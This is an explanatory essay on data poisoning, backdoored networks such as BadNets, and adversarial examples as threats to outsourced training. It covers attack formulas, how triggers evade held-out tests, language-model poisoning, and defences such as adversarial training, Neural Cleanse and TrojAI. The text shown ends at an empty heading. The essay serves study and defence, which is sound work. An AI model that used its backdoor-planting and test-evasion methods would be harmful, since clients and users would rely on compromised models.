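# Data poisoning and adversarial examples as a threat to outsourced and crowd-sourced training of neural networks

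## Outsourced training, crowd-sourced training and what a held-out test measures

Data poisoning and adversarial examples are two ways for an attacker to make a neural network give wrong answers that the attacker chooses. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some of the network's training examples. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has changed slightly to fool a network that is already trained. Both attacks are older than today's large networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) records adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004 and a first poisoning attack, on software for detecting computer worms, in 2006. These attacks matter more when the people who use a network did not make it, because the users then rely heavily on checking its accuracy on examples they kept back. A network can pass that check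 and still make the errors the attacker intended.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In an image classifier, the input is the image's pixel values and the output is a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds further adjustable constants and applies a fixed non-linear function to the results. A "deep" network has many layers. An engineer chooses the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and the non-linear function, and training sets the weights.

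Training a neural network requires a training set, such as photographs of road signs labeled with their names. A program starts with more or less random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total error. Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the right answer is the next word of an existing text, so nobody has to label anything. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose.

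Nobody can reliably predict a network's behaviour by inspecting its millions of weights, so people test it instead. In the standard method, a held-out test, the client keeps some labelled examples out of training and then measures how many of them the finished network classifies correctly. If it classifies 9,500 of 10,000 held-out road signs correctly, its accuracy is 95%. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so this figure estimates the network's average accuracy on inputs of that kind.

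### Why training goes to outsiders

The most obvious reason to outsource training is cost. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) estimates that training an image network takes many processors weeks of work. Two days before a big conference deadline that year, the hourly rate for a machine with sixteen graphics processors on Amazon's cloud reached 144 dollars, the maximum possible. Expertise is also scarce, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out; a bank may own plenty of computers but employ nobody who can train a good model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that training also requires data and energy, and that only a few laboratories now train the large general models that many others build on.

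Outsourced training includes both having another party train a model and starting from a model that another party trained. Clients often download a finished model and fine-tune it, which Gu and colleagues estimated would take a few hours on a single graphics processor. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count over 100,000 public datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face and more than 250 million downloads of its top four models.

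In crowd-sourced training, many contributors supply data, labels, preferences or computing power, and the developer does not trust them individually. Developers accept this because no single organisation could write as much text as the web contains or have its own staff label millions of images. Sometimes the useful data are also on phones or in hospitals, and the owners will not hand the data over.

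### Whom the client has to trust

| Untrusted party | What that party controls | What the client or developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hired trainer | The whole training run and the final weights | The architecture and her held-out data |
| Publisher of a downloadable model | The weights she starts from | Her fine-tuning and her held-out data |
| Authors of scraped text | A small part of the pretraining text | The rest of the text, the filtering, the training run |
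| Annotator | Labels or preferences on the items he receives | The choice of items, the training run |
| Participant who lends a computer | His own data and the model updates he sends | The rule for combining updates |

The hired trainer has the most freedom. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues describe, the client sends him an architecture and a training set and gets weights back. During training, he may add examples, relabel them, change the learning algorithm's settings or set weights by hand. According to NIST, an attacker might also alter the source code, including the random number generator. However, the trainer must return weights that fit the client's architecture, and he never sees her held-out data.

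A malicious publisher of a pretrained model has less control than a hired trainer, because he may not know the client's task and his tampering has to survive her fine-tuning. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns of attackers who put material on web pages that a crawler will collect later. These attackers have even less control, since they can't choose the rest of the text or how the developer trains on it.

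An annotator controls the labels but not the training examples, whereas some contributors control only the examples. NIST describes an attacker who submits program files to a service that collects suspected malware, where antivirus software outside his control labels them. This limits him to clean-label poisoning, in which every altered training example still carries the label a human would give it.

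In federated learning, participants lend their computers to train a shared model. Each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends back only a model update, which is the resulting change to the weights. A central server merges the updates. The developer cannot inspect the data because they stay on the participants' computers. A dishonest participant can corrupt their data or send whatever update they like.

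### Four kinds of attack

An attacker can create an adversarial example without taking part in training. The attacker takes a finished network, which may have been trained honestly, and looks for a small change to an input that produces a wrong output. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a program written without malice.

Some attackers poison training data to make a network perform badly on all inputs. Early attackers of spam filters used training messages that were spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail too. This is the easiest kind of poisoning for a client to catch because, as NIST observes, the drop in performance is large and usually shows up in standard measures. Poisoning that affects a single class of inputs can also be easy to notice. Gu and colleagues discuss an attack on collaborative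 training in which poisoning 10% of the data caused errors on a target class 99% of the time, and they expect that a held-out test would have exposed it.

Other poisoners target a few chosen inputs, such as a particular file that they want a malware detector to let through. The attacker does not have to modify that file later, because training on the poisoned data has already made the detector misclassify it. The detector handles other files as before, so its accuracy hardly changes.

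In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the network to behave differently when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, phrase or other property. The attacker can then add the trigger to inputs at will. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, though a hired trainer can also plant a backdoor through the code. An input with a trigger can look much like an adversarial example, but the maker of an adversarial example has to find an existing weakness in the network, while the backdoor attacker chooses the trigger beforehand and can choose an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues also doubt that a cure for adversarial examples would cure backdoors, since neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

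Usage varies somewhat. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers reserve "poisoning" for tampering with the data while others include tampering with the training procedure, and they call the latter model poisoning. Three measurements recur whatever the wording. The poison rate is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For the attack success rate, the experimenter applies the trigger to $N$ test inputs and counts the share for which the model $M$ gives the attacker's target label $y_t$:

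$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[M(T(x_i)) = y_t\right]$$

Here $T(x_i)$ is the $i$-th input with the trigger added, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the attacker only wants to cause errors, every wrong label counts as a success, so a clean model with a 5% error rate would already score about 5%. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and does not reduce clean accuracy. The client can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate, because she does not know the trigger.

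### The acceptance rule and rare triggers

In Gu and colleagues' account, a cautious client tests the returned network on her held-out data and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target $a^*$. The target may come from her knowledge of the field, a service agreement with the trainer, or the accuracy of a simpler model that she trained in-house. This test protects her against a lazy or incompetent trainer, who cannot easily fake a good score on data he has never had. It protects her much less against a backdoor, which may barely change accuracy on clean data. Gu and colleagues' backdoored road-sign network lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

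Suppose a share $p$ of natural inputs contain the trigger, the network is wrong on all of them, and its clean accuracy is $c$. Its accuracy on natural data is then $c(1-p)$, so on average it meets the target $a^*$ as long as $p \le 1 - a^*/c$. With a clean accuracy of 96% and a target of 95%, the trigger could appear in about 1% of natural inputs and the network would still meet the target on average. A target taken from a simpler in-house model probably allows a larger share, since people usually hire a trainer to get a better model.

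An attacker would normally choose something far rarer. NIST in fact makes rarity a condition of success, because a trigger that is common in normal use would damage the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. The chance that $n$ randomly drawn test items include at least one triggered input is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test of 10,000 items has about a 1% chance of including it. In the other 99% of cases, the trigger has no effect on the measured accuracy. Even if the trigger does appear, one extra error in 10,000 changes the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. For a network that is right 95% of the time, sampling error alone is about 0.22 points on a test of that size, so the client would almost certainly make the same decision about accepting the network with or without the triggered item.

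A larger test set is of limited help in finding the backdoor. If one input in a million triggers it, the client needs about three million labelled items for a 95% chance of including at least one such input. A network with 95% accuracy makes about 150,000 errors on those items. About three of these errors are due to the backdoor, and the client has no obvious way to tell which.

Actual tests are much smaller. Language models are typically evaluated on hundreds to thousands of queries but receive billions a day in use, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million trigger would occur by chance about a thousand times daily. Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy for rare failures in general, which need not be deliberate. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour,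 even if it did not do so on the first try, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

It is hard to see how this extrapolation would work for a well-made backdoor. It depends on near misses in the test data, which a backdoor need not produce. It also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but the backdoor's owner supplies the trigger deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest trainer, who then sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The applicants who pay for these changes are not a random sample, so the bank's random spot-checks of ordinary applicants do not measure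 how the classifier treats them.

If the trigger never occurs in natural data, as with a pattern of pixels that no camera would record, then $p$ is zero, the formula gives zero for every $n$, and no amount of held-out testing will reveal the backdoor. The client would have to examine the network in some other way, and that can also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved a related result for a class of deep networks.

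All of this assumes that the held-out labels are correct. A developer who draws her test set from a crowd-sourced pool cannot assume this, because poisoned items in the pool end up in both the training set and the test set. If those items have false labels, the test counts a backdoored network's wrong answers as correct on inputs that trigger the backdoor.

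## Adversarial examples: small input changes that defeat an accurate network

A trainer can be honest and competent and still deliver a network that a stranger can fool at will. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found this in deep image classifiers that did well on held-out tests. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and had a computer search for the smallest change $r$ to the pixels that would produce $l$. The search minimised

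$$c\,|r| + L(f(x+r),\, l),$$

where $|r|$ is the size of the change, $L$ measures how far the network's output $f(x+r)$ is from the label $l$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily a large change counts. The search needs the network's weights, because it uses them to calculate how the output responds to each pixel.

A network classified altered photographs of quite different things as "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but still left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on separate parts of the data and found that images made to fool one network often fooled another. An attacker who can't get the client's weights can therefore train his own network, make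 images that fool it, and try them on the client's network.

Their explanation was that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Each pocket is so improbable that a test set almost never includes a point from it, yet the pockets are so densely spread that nearly every test image is close to one.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation a year later. Consider a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. An attacker who can change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$ lowers the total most by subtracting $\epsilon$ from every input with a positive weight and adding $\epsilon$ to every input with a negative one. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the total falls by $\epsilon m n$.

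Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, the weights have size 0.1 and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. One input moves the total by only 0.001, but all of them together move it by 1.0. If the changes have random directions instead, most of them cancel, and the total typically moves by

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03.$$

The attacker can thus easily push a score of 0.5 below zero. Random changes of the same size have less than a one in $10^{54}$ chance of lowering the score by 0.5, so a client could test with random noise indefinitely without finding the weakness. The gap widens with more inputs. With the same weights and 100,000 inputs, which is fewer than many photographs have, aligned changes move the total by 100 and random changes move it by about 0.3.

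Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because engineers prefer components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. If so, the attacker can skip the long search. He calculates the gradient of the network's error $J$ with respect to the input, meaning how fast the error rises as each input number rises, and keeps only the signs:

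$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\eta$ for the change to the input. Every input number moves by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes one calculation per image.

The method caused errors in a wide variety of models. A linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on the altered digits. On all ten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a linear classifier got 99.9% wrong and a deeper network 89.4%. A deep network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, got 87.15% wrong at $\epsilon = 0.1$. It also gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so a client could not have filtered them out by rejecting uncertain answers. That filter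 would have worked better on a radial basis function network, a type that is confident only about inputs near a learned centre. This network got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. A network misclassified one photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, after each pixel value was changed by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

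Random noise is a poor test of a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and training on it also gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the deeper digit network on images with random changes of size $\epsilon$, it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits.

### Why accurate networks have this weakness

The linear account predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues found this when they moved an image steadily further in the gradient-sign direction and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances. The linear account also explains some of the transfer between networks. Among digits that both a deep network and a linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Averaging over twelve networks hardly helped, and the error rate was still 91.1%. Goodfellow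 and colleagues don't claim that linearity explains every such mistake.

Other theorists attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Even if the errors all sit in one round cap, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points, a typical point on the sphere is only about 0.07 away from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only increases the 0.07 to about 0.15. If natural images were spread out like this, every classifier that made any errors would have one close to almost every input, and improving its average accuracy would increase the distance to the nearest error only very slowly.

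Natural images are not spread evenly over a sphere, however, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that theories of this sort often fail to capture what networks do in practice. They look to the data instead. A feature, in their terms, is any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an input. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and it is robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

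$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}.$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it predict the correct label. If a faint texture that people cannot see predicts "cat" well, the network will use it as readily as ears or a tail, and an attacker can then change the texture without changing the ears.

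To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image imperceptibly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A clear picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

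In a harder version, they relabeled the images by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A network that learned visible shapes from this set would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero, but the network scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the network scored 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one. Only the imperceptible changes to the training images could have taught the network the right classes, so at least some adversarial changes carry information that is valid for ordinary images.

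They also did the reverse, making images that kept only what an already hardened network responded to. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. This is hard to explain by geometry alone, since the number of dimensions was the same as before.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the hidden features are really useful. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network can learn nothing that generalizes, so hidden features cannot be the only cause. The linearity and hidden-feature explanations are also more compatible than the arguments for them suggest. Linearity explains how small changes can add up to a large one, and hidden features help explain why training gives networks weights that respond to such changes. The experiment with the mislabelled images seems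 to be the best evidence, because it changed the supposed cause and measured the effect.

The network learned from the imperceptible changes during training, so a stranger who supplies training images can alter them to exploit the same sensitivity that an attacker exploits in a finished network, even if he leaves their labels correct.

### Training against the worst case

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers to the attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a min-max problem:

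$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $L$ without altering any input number by more than $\epsilon$. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights $\theta$ that keep this worst loss small on average. For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit colour value.

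Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it. They start from a small random change, then repeatedly take a gradient-sign step and clip any number that exceeds the limit. Ten steps are common on CIFAR-10, and each round of training then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a one-step version on digits, giving ordinary and attacked images equal weight. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network became slightly more accurate on clean digits. On photographs, the defence has reduced accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and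 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss was 14.0 points.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, we would expect some loss, because adversarial training stops the network from relying on features that do predict the label. The features that remain aren't necessarily the ones people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, concludes that robust networks need not categorise images as humans do.

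### Defences that failed when re-tested

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. A weak attack misses some input changes that would make the network misclassify an image, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value.

Many published defences proved robust only against weak attacks. Gradient-based attacks follow the slope of the network's error. Some defences make that slope flat, jagged or random, so the attack fails even though images that fool the network are just as close to the original as before. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which need the network's weights and one of which needs only its outputs. In a version of the leaderboard from about late 2020, four published defences had clean accuracies of 89% to 94% on CIFAR-10 but robust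 accuracies of 0% to 1.35%. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein, who assembled AutoAttack, re-tested more than 50 defended models and found robustness overstated by more than ten points in most cases.

This still happens, though some researchers now report the stronger test themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to guide training. These classifiers kept about 56% accuracy under a standard gradient attack on CIFAR-10, compared with about 5% for ordinarily trained ones. Under one component of AutoAttack, the figures were 16.71% and 15.42%, so the advantage almost disappeared.

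A client should be especially careful with a robustness figure from the trainer. The defences on the leaderboard were presumably honest mistakes, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer could make a classifier look robust on purpose.

### Current figures, and what larger models have changed

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been real but slow. An ordinary network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 reached 44%, and the best entries reached about 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023. Bunzel gives these figures for the most robust models on the leaderboard as of July 2026:

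| Image set | Largest change per number | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All three date from 2024, as does the newest model on the leaderboard. A September 2026 preprint, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, claims 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Its network is partly random, so the test has to average over repeated runs, and the results are not directly comparable with those in the table. Given what happened to earlier defences, it would be wise to wait for an independent re-test.

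Larger models and more data account for part of the progress. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy with 300 million synthetic training images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller networks to see how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of data, and their fitted curves level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, likewise found that extra computing power improves robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy.

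The 90% ceiling is partly due to the test itself. When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, the volunteers often disagreed with the official label too. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so human accuracy would also be near 90%. The leaderboard's 75% should therefore be compared with about 90%, which still leaves a gap of about 15 points on tiny pictures in ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that hardening large general-purpose models may be impractical if even this problem is unsolved, but they infer this from small image classifiers, and their curves do not cover general-purpose models.

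### What average accuracy leaves out

A held-out test estimates average-case error, the chance that the network is wrong on an input drawn at random. Worst-case error is the chance that a random input has at least one wrong answer within the permitted distance:

$$\text{average-case: } \Pr\left[f(x) \neq y\right], \qquad \text{worst-case: } \Pr\left[\exists\,\delta,\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon:\ f(x+\delta) \neq y\right].$$

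A network's error rate under the worst permitted changes to its test images can never be lower than its error rate on the unchanged images, but it can be almost any amount higher. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may change by up to eight steps either way, the image has up to $10^{3780}$ permitted versions, and the held-out test includes only one of them.

Choosing by average accuracy can favour the more fragile network. A client who requires 90% accuracy would accept the ordinary network on the leaderboard, at 94.78%, and reject the one from Madry and colleagues, at 87.14%, although an attacker can defeat the ordinary network on every test image and the other on roughly half. That may well be the right decision for sorting holiday photographs, where nobody gains from an error, but it is a poor one for a bank whose applicants can adjust their applications.

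If the client has the weights, she can do better than this by running a suite of attacks on her held-out images and setting a target for robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. Her test covers only the kind of change she searches over. A small sticker on a road sign alters a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so a network could pass her test and still contain a backdoor triggered by a sticker.

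## BadNets: a hired trainer returns a network with a backdoor

Gu and colleagues played the role of a dishonest hired trainer. They called their backdoored image networks BadNets and considered both kinds of outsourced training: a network trained to order and a downloaded network that the client adapts.

The weights a trainer returns have to fit the client's architecture, so he can't add a second network that checks each image for the trigger, or a last layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is there. Gu and colleagues instead got the client's own network to do both, through ordinary training on poisoned data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, labelled the copies with the answer they wanted and trained the network on the original images and the copies together.

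### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first experimented with handwritten digits, which a network with four layers of weights and no backdoor classified with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern, placed in a corner that is dark in every clean image so that no natural digit could activate the backdoor. With the single pixel, they trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. Error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the triggered digits.

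BadNets also describes a network trained to answer with the next digit up whenever the trigger was present, so it had to recognise both the true digit and the trigger. It gave the intended wrong answer on over 99% of triggered images. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, so a client who compared the two on this measure would have had no reason to prefer the one without the backdoor.

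A poison rate of 10% was enough to implant the backdoor. Higher rates made the trigger more reliable but also increased the error on clean digits, so a trainer has a reason to keep the rate low. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked, which someone who only supplies data could not have done.

The second experiment used a network that finds and classifies road signs in pictures taken from a car. The data consisted of 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues digitally pasted one of three small pictures, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs.

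| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Backdoor: yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor: picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor: picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The yellow-square backdoor cost 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Suppose the client tests on 1,000 images. For a network with 90% accuracy, the standard error of her measurement is

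$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or 0.95 points, so chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.7. She would need about 7,300 images before 0.7 points equalled two standard errors. Even then, she would have to know that honest training would have given her 90.0%, and she hired a trainer because she couldn't do that training herself.

The bomb backdoor would have been easier to catch. It lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs by 12 points, and the standard error on a test with only 100 such signs is about three points. A client who checked each class separately and knew roughly what accuracy to expect might well have questioned the result. The version in which the yellow square produced a random wrong label would also have been easier to catch. That network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the honest network on the same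 images, but its clean accuracy was 3.6 points below the honest network's. Gu and colleagues call this difference marginal, although it is nearly four standard errors on 1,000 images. Some of their backdoors would pass only if the client set a lenient accuracy target, although the best would pass a strict test.

The researchers also tested the attack on a real stop sign near their office. They stuck a yellow note on the sign and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

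### How the backdoor survived retraining

Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger. The road-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles. However, in the last layer that extracts visual features, three groups of neurons (individual outputs of a layer) were active only when the trigger was present. The other neurons behaved much the same with and without it.

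Those neurons matter to a client who downloads the network and adapts it to a new task. In a common form of transfer learning, the client keeps the layers of an image network that extract features and retrains only the last few, which turn the features into labels. Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored US network this way to five classes of Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images, and did the same with a US network that had no backdoor.

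The network derived from the honest one had an accuracy of 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger pasted on. The network derived from the backdoored one scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. The client would have chosen the backdoored model based on the held-out test.

Gu and colleagues then amplified the trigger neurons before handing over the model. At a moderate setting, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network on the same images and consistent with the average fall of 25% in their summary. Clean accuracy fell to 68.3%, which a client with a good estimate of honest performance could have noticed. The loss on triggered signs was much smaller without amplification, so the often-quoted 25% applies to an attacker who accepts some risk of detection.

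The backdoor also stopped producing a label of the attacker's choice and only made the network less accurate. This is probably because the trigger neurons stay inactive on clean Swedish images, so retraining has little effect on how the new layers respond to those neurons. When a trigger later activates them, they add a large and more or less arbitrary signal to the calculation.

In 2017, an attacker could have gotten such a model to clients in several ways. The most popular source of pretrained image networks was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 models. An attacker could edit the wiki to add a model or redirect an existing link, or break into the outside server that stored the weights. Each model's page was supposed to list a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does, but Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without one. For one popular model,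 the hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch.

BadNets recommended digital signatures, which would let a client confirm that the network file is the one its publisher released. A signature would not help against a dishonest publisher, so the client would still need some way to examine the network itself.

### Searching for the trigger

The best-known check for a backdoor is Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse, which *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes as the first method to reconstruct triggers. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that, when pasted onto any image, makes the network give that label. In a road-sign network without a backdoor, making every sign register as a speed limit should take a large patch. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one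 label, which should therefore need a much smaller patch than the rest.

The search resembles the one for adversarial examples, except that a single pattern has to work on all of the client's clean images $x_i$. For a label $t$, it minimises

$$\sum_i L\big(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,q),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where $q$ is the pattern and $m$ is a mask that sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. The constant $\lambda$ determines how heavily the search penalises a large mask. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, the client repeats the search for every label and then looks for an outlier among the resulting sizes $s_t$:

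$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{\lvert s_t - \text{median}(s)\rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. If the median patch covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 10 and one label needs only 30 pixels, the index for that label is about 4.7. The client would then suspect a backdoor, and the 30-pixel patch would give her an approximate copy of the trigger. She can paste this copy on correctly labelled images and retrain the network on them to ignore it.

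This check needs the weights and some clean images, and it assumes that the trigger sends images of every class to the same label. The backdoor that raised each digit's label by one does not fit that assumption. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the method also becomes less effective as triggers get larger, and that retraining works much less well if the reconstructed pattern differs from the real one. The amount of computation grows with the number of labels.

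False alarms are harder to deal with. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned. For one CIFAR-10 network, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. A network without a backdoor can still have adversarial patterns that work on almost any image, and Neural Cleanse cannot directly distinguish these from planted triggers. It can also miss the small patches that Wang and colleagues designed it to find, because its search sometimes gets stuck at a poor solution.

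### Pruning and trained detectors

Gu and colleagues suggested inspecting the parts of a network that are never active during validation. A method called Fine-Pruning removes them. The client runs clean images through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data to recover lost accuracy. She doesn't have to know the trigger or even whether there is one. This should work well on a network like the road-sign BadNet, whose trigger neurons were separate from the others, but less well if the same neurons are used for both the trigger and the normal task.

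A third approach is to train a detector on examples. The client, or a laboratory on her behalf, trains many networks, plants backdoors in half of them, and trains a classifier to tell the two halves apart. Some detectors use only statistics of the weights, while others use the network's responses to inputs. Because these detectors are trained on backdoors that the client or laboratory planted, they may miss one that an attacker made differently.

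Such methods are hard to compare using their inventors' own tests. The largest independent comparison came from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe its results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The programme began in 2020 and sought automatic checks that an outsourcing client could run before using a model. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights. Roughly half of the models had backdoors. The research teams could practise on some of the models. For the official test, NIST ran the teams' software on models they had never seen, using machines without an internet connection.

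### What TrojAI's detectors could find

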